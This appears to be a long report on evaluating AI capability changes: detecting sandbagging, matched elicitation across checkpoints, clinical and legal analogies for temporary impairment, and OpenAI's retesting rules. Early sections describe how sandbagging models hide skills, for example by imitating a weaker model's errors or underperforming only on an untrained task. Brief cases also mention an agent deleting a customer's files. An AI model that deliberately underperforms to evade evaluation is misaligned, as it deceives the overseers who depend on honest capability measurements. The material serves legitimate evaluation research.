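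Another approach is to study the pattern of wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, did so largely by favouring certain positions in the list, choosing options E and F 58% of the time. Shuffling the options would show whether a model is choosing by position or by content. Cedar's training suggests that a more careful sandbagger might avoid such patterns by making a weaker model's ordinary mistakes.

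Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations. Taylor and colleagues' investigators trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect dishonesty. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also responded to the honest models' double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites recent work in which probes behaved differently from model to model and transferred poorly between kinds of deception.

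Adding random noise to the weights can also disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. Noise briefly improved Jang and colleagues' programming model when the cue was present, but only harmed it without the cue. In the auditing game, the difference between tasks where the models were sandbagging and tasks where they were not was too small to be reliable. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on the sandbagged tasks and 1.04 times on the others.

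### How much effort is enough

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or train for one more day, so the effort needs a limit. Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score that represents what a model can do with an amount of extra prompting, computation and fine-tuning comparable to what a motivated bad actor would use. A developer can estimate that amount, but the result then depends on which attacker the developer assumes. The same model could count as lacking a capability if the attacker is a lone amateur and as having it if the attacker is a well-funded state.

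They admit that the right amount of effort is still an open question. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort than any likely attacker, after adjusting for the quality of the work, but they think this is probably too conservative and not the best use of safety resources.

Redwood Research distinguishes two questions, and comparing the testers' effort with that of an attacker answers only one of them, which is how much people could get out of a model at most by working on it. Estimating this is called *human-bounding elicitation*. The evaluator's testers stand in for the attackers, so the estimate is sound if the testers have at least as much skill and labour. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. Once a model's weights are public, no team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on it, because methods keep improving.

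*Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates what the model might do by itself in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to extract anything. The danger is that ordinary inputs bring out an ability or behaviour that the evaluation didn't, as the coding format did for Dubiński and colleagues' misaligned models. Hiring more testers helps less here, because the evaluator has to show that the elicitation would have removed any underperformance that matters.

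Redwood Research uses an example of ten dangerous tasks to illustrate the difficulty. One of the tasks is secretly cooperating with another model. The evaluator trains the model on five tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on the cooperation task, a random split has a 50% chance of putting that task in the test half. The training then misses the behaviour it was supposed to remove, and the low test score looks like inability. Oak escaped in a similar way. Adding tasks reduces the risk only if some of them resemble the one the model sandbags on.

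### Comparing two checkpoints with equal effort

Testing two checkpoints with unequal effort can make a skill appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint with a plain prompt and it scores 62%. After further training, the developer gives the new checkpoint worked examples and a search tool, and it scores 74%. This looks like a gain of 12 points, but if the old checkpoint would have scored 75% with the same help, the training slightly reduced the skill. Testing thoroughly before training and hastily afterward can instead make an intact skill look lost. In the auditing game, a single demonstration added ten points to the scores of two honest models, which gives an idea of the size of such errors.

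Trying more prompts raises the best score even if the prompts are all equally good. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores will exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or five points. The effect is smaller when all ten prompts use the same questions, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. Comparing the best of ten prompts for one checkpoint with a single prompt for the other therefore biases the result in favor of the first.

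A matched design avoids both problems:

1. Before testing either checkpoint, write down the prompts, the number of attempts per question, the tools, the limit on reasoning length, and the data and computation for fine-tuning.
2. Give both checkpoints the same search. Using only the old checkpoint's best prompt on the new one isn't enough, because different models respond to different prompts. The same applies to learning rates.
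3. Choose the best method for each checkpoint on one set of questions, and score it on another set that neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning has used.
4. Report the plain score and the best score for each checkpoint, and count refusals and technical failures separately from wrong answers.

The best result for each checkpoint may come from a different method. The comparison is still fair because capability concerns what each checkpoint can do after an equal search. The table uses made-up percentages to show how an evaluator might read the results for an old checkpoint and three possible successors.

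| Checkpoint | Plain prompt | Best prompt and tools | After fine-tuning | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 84 | 86 | Reference |
| New, case A | 60 | 83 | 85 | The default behaviour changed and the skill is intact |
| New, case B | 60 | 63 | 85 | The skill was hidden, or the fine-tuning taught it |
| New, case C | 60 | 63 | 66 | The skill is damaged, or the methods failed |

Plain scores alone would show the same 20-point loss in all three cases. Case B needs the controls used in recovery tests. In case C, the evaluator can lock a copy of the old checkpoint with a password and apply the same methods to it. If the methods recover the skill in the locked copy but not in the new checkpoint, weak methods become a less likely explanation, although the skill might be hidden differently in the new checkpoint.

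All of this requires access to both checkpoints, and companies often withdraw old versions. An evaluator who has only the old scores can still run the new checkpoint with exactly the same prompts, tools and limits, then compare the scores. Any higher scores from newer methods belong in a separate column, since nobody knows how the old checkpoint would have scored with those methods.

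## How medicine and law assess temporary impairment

Doctors and judges have long had to tell temporary from lasting impairment. An elderly patient who doesn't know what month it is may recover within a week or may have dementia, and a memory test that day can't show which. Doctors have developed rules about when to test, what to rule out first and how far a score must fall to count. Courts also have to decide which point in time matters, because a judge may need to know a defendant's mental state today, at the time of the crime or six months from now.

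### Delirium before dementia

*Delirium* is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that comes and goes over hours or days, often during an infection or after an operation. *Dementia* is a chronic decline that interferes with independent life. Many patients have both. Nearly every cognitive test requires attention, so a patient with delirium will score badly on tests of memory, language or planning whether or not those abilities have declined.

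DSM-5-TR, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, classes dementia as a major neurocognitive disorder. One of the criteria, which *Major mild neurocognitive disorder* reproduces, is that the deficits "do not occur exclusively in the context of a delirium". Because of the word "exclusively", a patient who has both conditions can still receive the diagnosis. For example, a woman whose family noticed memory problems a year before her operation can be diagnosed even though she became delirious afterwards, as long as her confusion after the operation isn't the only evidence.

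NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England's health service, advises doctors to investigate reversible causes of cognitive decline before they refer someone to a dementia specialist. These causes include delirium, depression, poor sight or hearing, and certain medicines. If doctors can't tell whether a patient has delirium, dementia or both, they should treat for delirium first. The treatment also works as a test, since any confusion that remains needs another explanation. NICE also warns doctors not to rule out dementia only because someone scored normally on a cognitive test.

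Once a patient is in hospital, it is often too late to measure what they could do before. *Sarcopenia and cognitive impairment after hip fracture in older adults*, a 2026 review, recommends reconstructing this baseline from the family, medical records and the everyday tasks the patient used to manage. Patients in intensive care are even harder to assess. In the trials covered by *Delirium-directed interventions and long-term cognitive outcomes in critically ill adults*, researchers could not test anyone's cognition at the start and waited until about three months after discharge, the earliest reliable time according to the review.

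Delirium is also easy to miss. *Recommendations for the nomenclature of cognitive change associated with anaesthesia and surgery* (Evered, Silbert and colleagues, 2018) cites rates of delirium after heart surgery ranging from 3%, when researchers searched patients' charts, to 53%, when they tested patients daily.

Lasting loss can follow a temporary state. *Recurrent delirium over 12 months predicts dementia* describes a study of 205 people aged 65 or over whose cognition researchers had already tested. Over the next year, 82 developed delirium in hospital. Delirium was associated with an extra decline of 1.8 points on a 30-point cognitive test and 8.8 times the odds of a new dementia diagnosis. Only 18 people received that diagnosis, so the odds estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1.9 to 41.4). The researchers adjusted for earlier cognition and severity of illness, but the study can't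 show whether delirium harms the brain or exposes a decline that had already begun.

### Waiting for memory to return after a head injury

After a serious head injury, a patient may be awake and talking but unable to remember the previous day, a condition doctors call *post-traumatic amnesia*. It ends when the patient can remember new information from one day to the next. In *Two Coarse Spatial Patterns of Altered Brain Microstructure Predict Post-traumatic Amnesia*, neuropsychologists considered the amnesia over when a patient had twice scored above 75 on the Galveston Orientation and Amnesia Test, a short set of questions about where the patient is and what they remember.

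Clinicians normally wait for post-traumatic amnesia to end before giving a full set of cognitive tests, because the amnesia affects more than memory. *Disconnection between the default mode network and medial temporal lobes* compared 11 patients with the amnesia to eight others whose injuries were about as severe and as recent. The study used a memory task to divide the patients, so the amnesic group did worse on memory by definition. But that group also did worse on other tasks, including one that measured how quickly patients chose between responses. A full assessment that week would have measured temporary impairment together with any lasting damage. For the first month after a coma, *Neuropsychological Assessment in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury* recommends scales that simply monitor how responsive the patient is.

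According to *Clinical Assessment on Days 1–14 for the Characterization of Traumatic Brain Injury*, the length of a patient's amnesia is a strong predictor of how well they will do, so the waiting period still provides useful information. But the measured length depends on the test. In a comparison of three tests, patients took longest to reach normal scores on the Westmead scale, and those who had passed the other two were often still agitated and forgetful. Opiate painkillers can also lower Westmead scores, so a patient may seem to have amnesia because of the treatment.

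### A month without alcohol or drugs

Heavy drinking and depression can each lead to the other. Psychiatrists mainly use timing to distinguish depression caused by drinking from an independent depressive disorder. DSM-5-TR treats it as evidence of an independent disorder if the depression began before the drinking, or if it continues for a substantial period (for example, about one month) after acute withdrawal or severe intoxication ends. *Depression in Opioid Use Disorder*, a 2026 review, likewise describes timing as the main basis for defining substance-induced depression in current diagnostic systems.

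Researchers who analysed a large American survey in the 2000s turned the idea into fixed rules. In *Prevalence and Co-Occurrence of Substance Use Disorders*, an episode of depression or anxiety that began after intoxication or withdrawal counted as independent only if it lasted more than a month after the intoxication or withdrawal ended. If the person had not been abstinent for a month, the episode counted as substance-induced. The rules classify every episode, including those of people who never stopped drinking. In these cases no one could observe whether the episode would have lasted without alcohol, yet the rules treat it as temporary.

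A month is also a compromise. *Comorbid mental disorders in substance users from a single catchment area* notes that some patients have withdrawal symptoms for several months, and that the time needed depends on the substance, the length of use and the symptoms. Many patients leave hospital long before four weeks or never stay abstinent that long. With a longer wait, clinicians would correctly classify more of the patients who completed it, but fewer patients would do so.

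### Why the diagnosis after surgery depends on the date

Patients, especially older ones, sometimes think less clearly for weeks or months after an operation. Until 2018, researchers called nearly all of this "postoperative cognitive dysfunction", but they disagreed about which tests to use, when to give them and how many a patient had to fail. Evered and colleagues, an international group of specialists, proposed terms that depend on the time since the operation.

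| When the problem appears | Term |
|---|---|
| In hospital, up to a week after the operation or until discharge, with the symptoms of delirium | Postoperative delirium |
| Up to 30 days | Delayed neurocognitive recovery |
| From 30 days to 12 months | Postoperative mild or major neurocognitive disorder |
| First diagnosed after 12 months | Mild or major neurocognitive disorder, with no reference to the operation |

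A patient whose symptoms and scores stay the same can therefore be diagnosed with delayed recovery on day 20 and a disorder on day 40. The group chose 30 days because the effects of drugs, pain, poor sleep, poor nutrition and stress have usually passed by then. It considered calling the earlier condition "early neurocognitive disorder" but rejected the name because it sounded too much like early Alzheimer's disease, although many and perhaps most of these patients recover. The limit is twelve months because doctors can't reasonably connect a problem that first appears after that with the operation. Even within the year, "postoperative" refers only to when the problem appeared, not to its cause.

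For a diagnosis, the patient, a relative or a doctor must also have noticed a problem, and tests must show a decline of one to two standard deviations for a mild disorder or at least two for a major one. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ.) A major disorder also requires a decline in everyday tasks, such as managing money. Comparing patients with the average for their age can miss losses in people who started well above it. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, someone who falls from 130 to 110 has lost more than one standard deviation but is still above average. Only an earlier score or the patient's own report would reveal the loss.

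### How large a change has to be

Even when there is an earlier score, the difference may be noise. The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed a measure for deciding this in individual patients, the *reliable change index*:

$$\text{RCI}=\frac{X_2-X_1}{SE_{\text{diff}}},\qquad SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{2}\times SD\sqrt{1-r}.$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are the person's two scores, $SD$ is the standard deviation of scores in a reference group, and $r$ is the test's reliability, usually the correlation between scores when the same people take the test twice. The term $SD\sqrt{1-r}$ estimates how far a single score differs from the person's true level. The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because both scores contain this error.

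On a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, one score has a standard error of 4.7 points and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 6.7. *Predictors of Long-Term Improvement Following Cognitive Remediation* uses the common threshold of 1.96 standard errors of the difference, which a person who hasn't changed would cross 5% of the time, counting both gains and losses. A change on this test must therefore exceed about 13 points to cross the threshold. With a reliability of 0.80, it would have to exceed about 19.

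Thresholds vary. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* counted a change as reliable beyond 1.0, which is less than seven points on the example test. At that threshold, about 16% of patients with no real change would appear to have declined on any given test. The older rule in surgical research, a drop of one standard deviation, is stricter on more reliable tests. A 15-point drop happens by chance about once in 80 cases when a test's reliability is 0.90, but about once in ten when it is 0.70.

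The index is also easy to misread. Someone who has not changed has a 5% chance of scoring beyond 1.96 in either direction. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, instead explains such a result as a 95% likelihood that the change isn't measurement error. That likelihood depends on how common real change is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have declined and the test catches 40 of them. About 24 of the other 950 will pass the threshold for decline by chance, so more than a third of the flagged patients have not declined.

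### Practice effects

People often do better the second time they take a test because they remember some of the questions or have worked out how to approach them. This improvement, the *practice effect*, can hide a real decline. The usual correction compares the patient's change with the average change in a control group that took the test twice over the same period:

$$\text{RCI}_{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{(X_2-X_1)-(M_2-M_1)}{SE_{\text{diff}}},$$

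where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the control group's average scores. Suppose a patient scores 100 before surgery and 94 afterwards, while the controls improve by eight points. On the example test, the six-point drop alone gives an index of −0.9, well within the range of chance. But the patient is 14 points below where practice should have put them, and the adjusted index is −2.1.

Each test needs its own correction for practice effects. In *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*, the correction was four points for drawing a complicated figure from memory and zero for copying the same figure. The choice of controls also matters. *Longitudinal neurobehavioral profiles in children and young adults* calculated the average practice effect from 62 people, all with the genetic condition under study. This identifies individuals who did better or worse than the others,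 but the correction would also have subtracted any slow decline that the condition caused across the whole group.

### Tests of effort

Scores also fall when people don't try. A claimant may exaggerate an injury to get more compensation, a defendant may hope to avoid a trial, and a patient in pain may give up. Psychologists check for this with tests that look harder than they are. In a common design, the person studies 50 drawings, then sees each one again beside a new drawing and picks the familiar one. Even people with quite serious memory problems usually do well, so a poor result casts doubt on the test-taker's other scores.

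Someone who has forgotten everything and guesses will get about 25 right. A guesser scores 17 or lower only 1.6% of the time, so a person with a score that low has probably recognised many of the drawings and deliberately chosen the wrong ones. Few people do this, so clinicians set the pass mark much higher, based on the scores of patients with genuine impairments. The higher mark detects more poor effort but also fails some people with severe dementia. When someone fails an effort test, their other scores from that session can't show how impaired they are, though they may still have a real impairment.

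### The moment a legal question concerns

A criminal court can't try a defendant who is unable to follow the trial. In *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for competence in federal cases. The defendant must have "sufficient present ability" to discuss the case with a lawyer in a reasonably rational way, and must understand the proceedings rationally and factually. The trial judge had found that Dusky knew the time and place and had some memory of events, but the Court ruled that this was not enough. It sent the case back for a hearing on his current competence, partly because it was difficult to determine what his condition had been more than a year earlier. If he was found competent, he would get a new trial.

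In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a defendant found unfit for trial was likely to recover. Indiana had charged Theon Jackson with two robberies. He was deaf and could not speak, read or write, and two doctors estimated that he had the mental level of a pre-school child. A judge found him unfit for trial and committed him to the state's mental health department until he was "sane". The state argued that the commitment was only temporary, since nobody had proved that he would never improve. But neither doctor expected him to become fit, and the Court found nothing in the record to suggest that treatment could help.

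Jackson had been confined for three and a half years when the Court ruled that a state holding someone solely because they are unfit for trial may do so only for the reasonable time needed to find out whether they will probably become fit in the foreseeable future. If they probably won't, the state must release them or use the ordinary procedure for committing people who face no charges. If they probably will, the state may keep holding them only if their progress towards fitness justifies it. The Court set no time limit, and *Forty Years After Jackson v. Indiana*, a 2012 study of how states had applied the ruling, still called for quantitative research on what a "reasonable period" should be.

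Jackson's lawyers also asked the Court to dismiss the charges, arguing that he had not been criminally responsible at the time of the robberies. The justices declined to decide this because responsibility at the time of an offence is a different issue from fitness for trial, and the Indiana hearing had not been about responsibility. A defendant may have understood what he was doing during the offence but later be too ill to stand trial, or the reverse.

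Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if a disturbance of the mind or brain, permanent or temporary, makes them unable to decide a particular matter "at the material time". Everyone is presumed to have capacity, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable ways of helping them, such as simpler language or pictures, have failed. Someone who remembers the relevant facts only briefly may still be able to make the decision. When others have to decide in a person's best interests, they must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. They have a strong reason to delay a non-urgent decision if the patient will probably be lucid tomorrow.

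Compensation for an injury often depends on whether the impairment is permanent. Schemes commonly rate permanent impairment only after *maximum medical improvement*, the point at which a condition has stabilised and further treatment is unlikely to change it much. A person can reach this point without recovering fully. Suppose a worker with a crushed hand has almost no grip in the first month, half the normal grip after surgery and 80% after a year of physiotherapy, with no improvement since. The scheme rates the missing 20%, because only the last measurement fairly reflects the lasting loss.

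### Models do not heal with time

Most of the clinical rules depend on waiting. Drugs leave the blood, swelling goes down and the brain partly recovers on its own, so waiting both treats the impairment and tests whether it is temporary. But a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them, so a checkpoint that can't do arithmetic because of changes to its weights will do no better a month later under the same conditions. With a commercial service, waiting can even mislead, because the operator may have replaced the model or repaired a server in the meantime.

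An evaluator therefore has to replace the waiting period with an action. If the suspected cause is in the context, the evaluator clears the context, which takes seconds. If it is in the weights, the evaluator trains the model for a stated amount on stated data, so "after 30 days" might become "after 20 updates on these examples". Such retraining is closer to rehabilitation than to healing. A stroke patient who walks again after months of exercises may have recovered the old skill or learned a new way of walking, and a retrained model may likewise have recovered its old capability or learned a new way to do the task.

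There is one case in which a model recovers without the evaluator intervening. Some skills collapse when a new round of training begins and return as it continues. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of that round is like giving a patient the full set of tests during post-traumatic amnesia, except that the model's recovery depends on training steps rather than days.

Delirium is an imperfect comparison for a conversation that has gone wrong, because delirium may do lasting harm by itself, while a conversation can do so only through saved text or further training. The survey rule for depression is also a warning against recording a failed test as temporary by default. If nobody has repeated the test in a new conversation, the cause of the failure is unknown.

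### Copies, resets and fair comparisons

A model can take the same test a hundred times without improving from practice, because its weights don't record earlier attempts and each session can begin with an empty context. Practice effects return if the questions get into saved memory or training data. Fine-tuning on problems much like those in the test is also a form of practice, so the new checkpoint may score higher than the old one even if its general skill hasn't changed. Psychologists would estimate the average gain from practice and subtract it, but for a model it is usually simpler to write new questions.

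Copying a model also allows controls that medicine can't have. Doctors can't observe the same patient over the same month both with and without an operation, so they compare patients with other people and hope the groups are alike. An evaluator with access to the weights can fine-tune one copy of a checkpoint and leave another unchanged. If both copies then answer the same questions with the same settings, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the fine-tuning. The old checkpoint also provides an exact baseline, which intensive care doctors lack. People who can reach a model only through a commercial service have neither advantage, so their position is closer to a doctor's.

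The reliable change index needs some adaptation for AI models. Clinicians use it to judge one person's change with error estimates from other people, because they can't test one patient 50 times in a short period. An evaluator can run the unchanged model 50 times and measure the variation directly. The clinical cut-offs of one and two standard deviations below the norm don't apply to models, because there is no natural population of similar models to supply the norm. A better guide is whether the loss affects something the model has to do, much as doctors look for a decline in everyday tasks before they diagnose a major disorder.

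Effort tests designed for people only partly carry over to AI models. A model that scores far below 25% on a long test with four options per question must be using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, unless the answer key is wrong. But a model that underperforms deliberately can get an ordinary-looking score by imitating a weaker model, as the previous section described. The more common kind of effort test is harder to adapt to models because it relies on knowing which tasks even badly impaired people can do, and a task that is easy for one model may be hard for another of similar general ability.

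### Matching the test to the moment

The legal rules apply better to AI models than the clinical ones do because they depend less on biology. Each legal rule begins with a question about a particular moment and has a counterpart for models.

| Legal question | What an evaluator would test |
|---|---|
| Is the defendant fit for trial now? | A copy of the current session, with its present weights, settings and context |
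| What was the person's mental state at the time of the offence? | The system as it was then, rebuilt from the saved checkpoint, settings and logs |
| Is fitness likely to return? | A short period of retraining, with a measurement of progress |
| Can this person make this decision, with help? | The particular task, with reasonable instructions and tools |
| How much of the impairment is permanent? | The remaining loss after retraining has stopped producing gains |

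Suppose a coding agent deleted a customer's files last Tuesday, 300 messages into a session. If the same model does well in a new session today, that doesn't show what went wrong on Tuesday, just as Jackson's hearing on his fitness for trial didn't establish his state of mind during the robberies. The Supreme Court doubted that anyone could reliably reconstruct Dusky's condition from a year earlier, but an operator who kept the weights, the settings and the complete context can restore an agent's earlier condition almost exactly. The restored agent may not delete the files again, so the operator will need many runs to estimate how likely the deletion was.

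The reasoning in Jackson's case also applies to claims that a model's loss of a skill is temporary. Indiana kept waiting because no one had proved that he would never recover. The Court instead required evidence that he would probably recover, and then signs of progress. A developer who describes a lost skill as "only suppressed" could meet a similar standard by showing how the model's score changes during retraining. If the score rises from 20% to 60% in ten updates, there is good reason to continue, but if it hasn't moved after 1,000, the claim needs other support. The Court made its rule to protect Jackson's liberty, whereas the reason to apply it to a model is that other people may rely on the developer's claim.

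The Mental Capacity Act requires people to try all practicable help before finding that someone lacks capacity, which resembles elicitation. The Act's presumption of capacity is also appropriate for dangerous capabilities, because a cautious evaluator assumes that the model has the capability until a serious search has failed to find it. For useful skills, the presumption can be harmful. A hospital that wants a model to check drug doses should assume that it can't do so reliably until tests under the hospital's own conditions show that it can.

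Maximum medical improvement has the least certain counterpart in AI models. Doctors have seen how thousands of crushed hands recover, so they can say when one has probably stopped improving. Nobody has comparable records for models, and a flat training curve doesn't always mean the skill is gone. An evaluator who calls a loss permanent should therefore state which kinds of retraining were tried and how long each score had stayed level, so that someone with a better method can reassess the claim.

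## When to run each evaluation

A single test before release shows how a model performs that day, but not whether fine-tuning changed it or whether a change will last. To find that out, an evaluator has to test at several points, starting before the change.

| When to test | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The starting score, and how much it varies by chance | Everything about the change |
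| Immediately after it, with the same questions and settings | Whether performance changed | Why it changed, and for how long |
| In a fresh session | Whether the old conversation was responsible | Whether the cause is in the weights, the servers or saved memory |
| Under matched elicitation | Whether equal effort with prompts and tools closes the gap | Whether retraining would close it |
| After brief recovery training | Whether the skill was only suppressed | Whether a skill that stays lost is erased |
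| After the further training a user is likely to apply | Whether a safeguard or repair survives that training | Whether it survives other training |
| On the exact version released | How the product behaves under the tested conditions | How it behaves in other uses, or after the next update |

A developer who has kept the old checkpoint can run the first test at any time. Customers of a commercial service often can't, so they should run it and record the scores before an update.

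During a long round of training, a skill can collapse early and return later. The developer should therefore test several checkpoints along the way and wait until the score has stopped changing to run the full assessment.

Recovery training changes the model being tested, and questions asked in a live session change that session, so evaluators should run both on copies. The order also depends on how long each evaluation takes. Testing in a fresh session takes one more run of the same questions, while a serious attempt at elicitation can take a team several weeks.

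For the sixth test, the developer has to guess what users will do. If customers can fine-tune the model, a reasonable minimum is to fine-tune it on a small and a large set of harmless examples, and on data like that of the largest customers. The prompts used after this fine-tuning should include cues that resemble any harmful data the model was trained on earlier. If only the developer can fine-tune the model, the relevant training is the developer's own next round of training.

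Developers often test a different version of a model from the one they release. The released version may be compressed to run faster, and it comes with filters, a system prompt and a default limit on reasoning. Any of these can change the model's answers, as Anthropic's lower reasoning default did in March 2026.

Even a test of the exact product will miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees' limited use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and restored limited access after improving the model's training and monitoring. Developers can draw on failures found during use when they write the next "before" test.

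### Keeping old checkpoints

Saved checkpoints let evaluators answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. If someone invents a better elicitation method, evaluators can apply it to last year's model to check whether a seemingly new capability was already there. If a released model has a strange habit, the developer can test a checkpoint from halfway through training to see which half the habit began in, then keep halving that period to find when it started. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests, provided the habit persisted once it appeared.

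To repeat an old test, a developer needs an archive of the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the tools, the serving software, the questions and the grader, which is often another model that also changes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and several times that if the archive includes everything needed to resume training exactly where it stopped. An early checkpoint may lack the released version's refusals, so the archive needs security at least as strong as the product's.

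### Different standards of proof

A dangerous capability counts even if it appears only briefly, as long as someone could recreate the conditions. A safety property, such as refusing to help with weapons, counts only if it survives the conditions expected in use. Let $D$ be the set of conditions that an attacker could recreate and $A(c)$ the model's success rate at the dangerous task under condition $c$. Let $U$ be the set of conditions expected in use and $S(c)$ the rate of safe behaviour. Then

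$$\text{danger: }\max_{c\in D}A(c)\ge\tau,\qquad\text{safety: }\min_{c\in U}S(c)\ge\sigma,$$

where $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are thresholds fixed in advance. One condition with a high enough success rate proves the danger, and one with too many failures disproves the safety. Trying more conditions can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum, so a developer who tests less will tend to get better-looking results on both. A report that finds no danger should therefore list the conditions that the evaluators tried.

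An agent might write a working cyberattack only after 300 messages of a particular project. The ability is transient because a new session removes it, but an attacker can save those messages and reload them at any time. A skill that appeared halfway through training and then vanished is a danger if someone could steal that checkpoint or retrain the final model to restore it. The skill would matter much less if it depended on a server fault that nobody outside could reproduce.

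A single high score can come from luck rather than from a capability that appeared briefly. On a ten-question test with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets at least eight right about four times in 10,000. If an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts on that model and the guesses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such score is roughly one in three. The evaluator should try to repeat any surprising success with new questions before reporting it.

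OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach to dangerous capabilities. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it also fine-tunes the model. It treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. If it suspects sandbagging, it either finds an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assumes a cautious upper limit for the model's true score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

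Later tests can settle whether a model has reached a capability level. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that further evaluations convinced the company that Astra did. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

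Developers increasingly present such evidence as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing. In a *red-teamed* case, the developer accepts that it can, and uses simulated attacks to argue that the safeguards are good enough. Because a real attacker may work harder than the testers, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

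Further training or a better elicitation method can make an inability case out of date. A red-teamed case can also go out of date when a filter, a system prompt or the set of people with access changes, even if the model stays the same.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a bank fine-tunes a model on its customer-service replies and wants to know whether the model can still solve loan-repayment problems. Every version of the model answers the same 1,000 questions.

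| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80% |
| After fine-tuning, in the team's existing session | 62% |
| After fine-tuning, in a fresh session | 62% |
| After 20 updates of recovery training | 79% |
| Control: the original model after the same 20 updates | 80% |

The 18-point drop is about nine standard errors even in an unpaired comparison, so chance doesn't explain it. The old conversation didn't cause it either, because the drop also appeared in a fresh session. The bank runs both versions on the same machines with the same settings, so the remaining explanation is the difference in their weights.

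The bank then retrains a copy on worked examples that show careful reasoning but contain no loans or interest calculations. The recovered share, or the part of the gap to the control that has closed, is

$$\frac{79-62}{80-62}=\frac{17}{18}\approx 94\%.$$

The control did not improve, although it had room to, and the examples did not demonstrate the skill. The retraining therefore probably restored a skill that the model already had but that had been suppressed.

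The 94% figure is approximate. Suppose the retrained copy and the control disagree on 90 questions, and the control is right on 50 of them. The one-point difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. Even if the 18-point gap were exact, the true share could be anywhere from about 84% to slightly over 100%, though the classification would be the same at either end.

The bank skipped matched elicitation. If a better prompt alone had brought the score back to 80%, the fine-tuning would only have changed the model's default behaviour, and the bank could have avoided retraining.

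If the bank releases the fine-tuned version, customers will still get the 62% performance. If it releases the retrained copy, it has to test that copy's customer-service replies too, because the retraining may have partly undone the fine-tuning. It should also repeat the loan test after the next round of training on service replies, because that training could suppress the skill again.

If the 1,000 questions had been about making a weapon and the developer planned to publish the weights, anyone who downloaded the fine-tuned model could restore the skill with 20 updates. The developer should therefore treat the model as scoring about 80%, not 62%.

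### Rules on when to test again

AI companies' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The policies are less clear about which later changes require a new evaluation.

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold not already addressed by its safeguards. It gives four examples:

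- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent, even one only for internal use, that substantially extends what AI systems can do;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if it makes the earlier reports no longer applicable;
- small updates, or smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

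The last item is partly circular, because OpenAI needs at least a quick test to learn that an update has unexpectedly improved a model's capability. In a footnote, the company says that a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below its High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

That rule is sensible for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can't cause severe harm doesn't need refusals to prevent it, but it would be a poor rule for safety properties. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples removed most of a model's refusals without making it more capable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so its tests for updated models may change.

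OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI commits to doing a new risk assessment and updating its report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

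For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between these reviews, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

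The six-month check therefore requires OpenAI to make a decision, but not necessarily to rerun any tests. Without testing, though, it is hard to know whether capabilities have materially changed. A paired comparison with an archived checkpoint would provide evidence of this with little effort.

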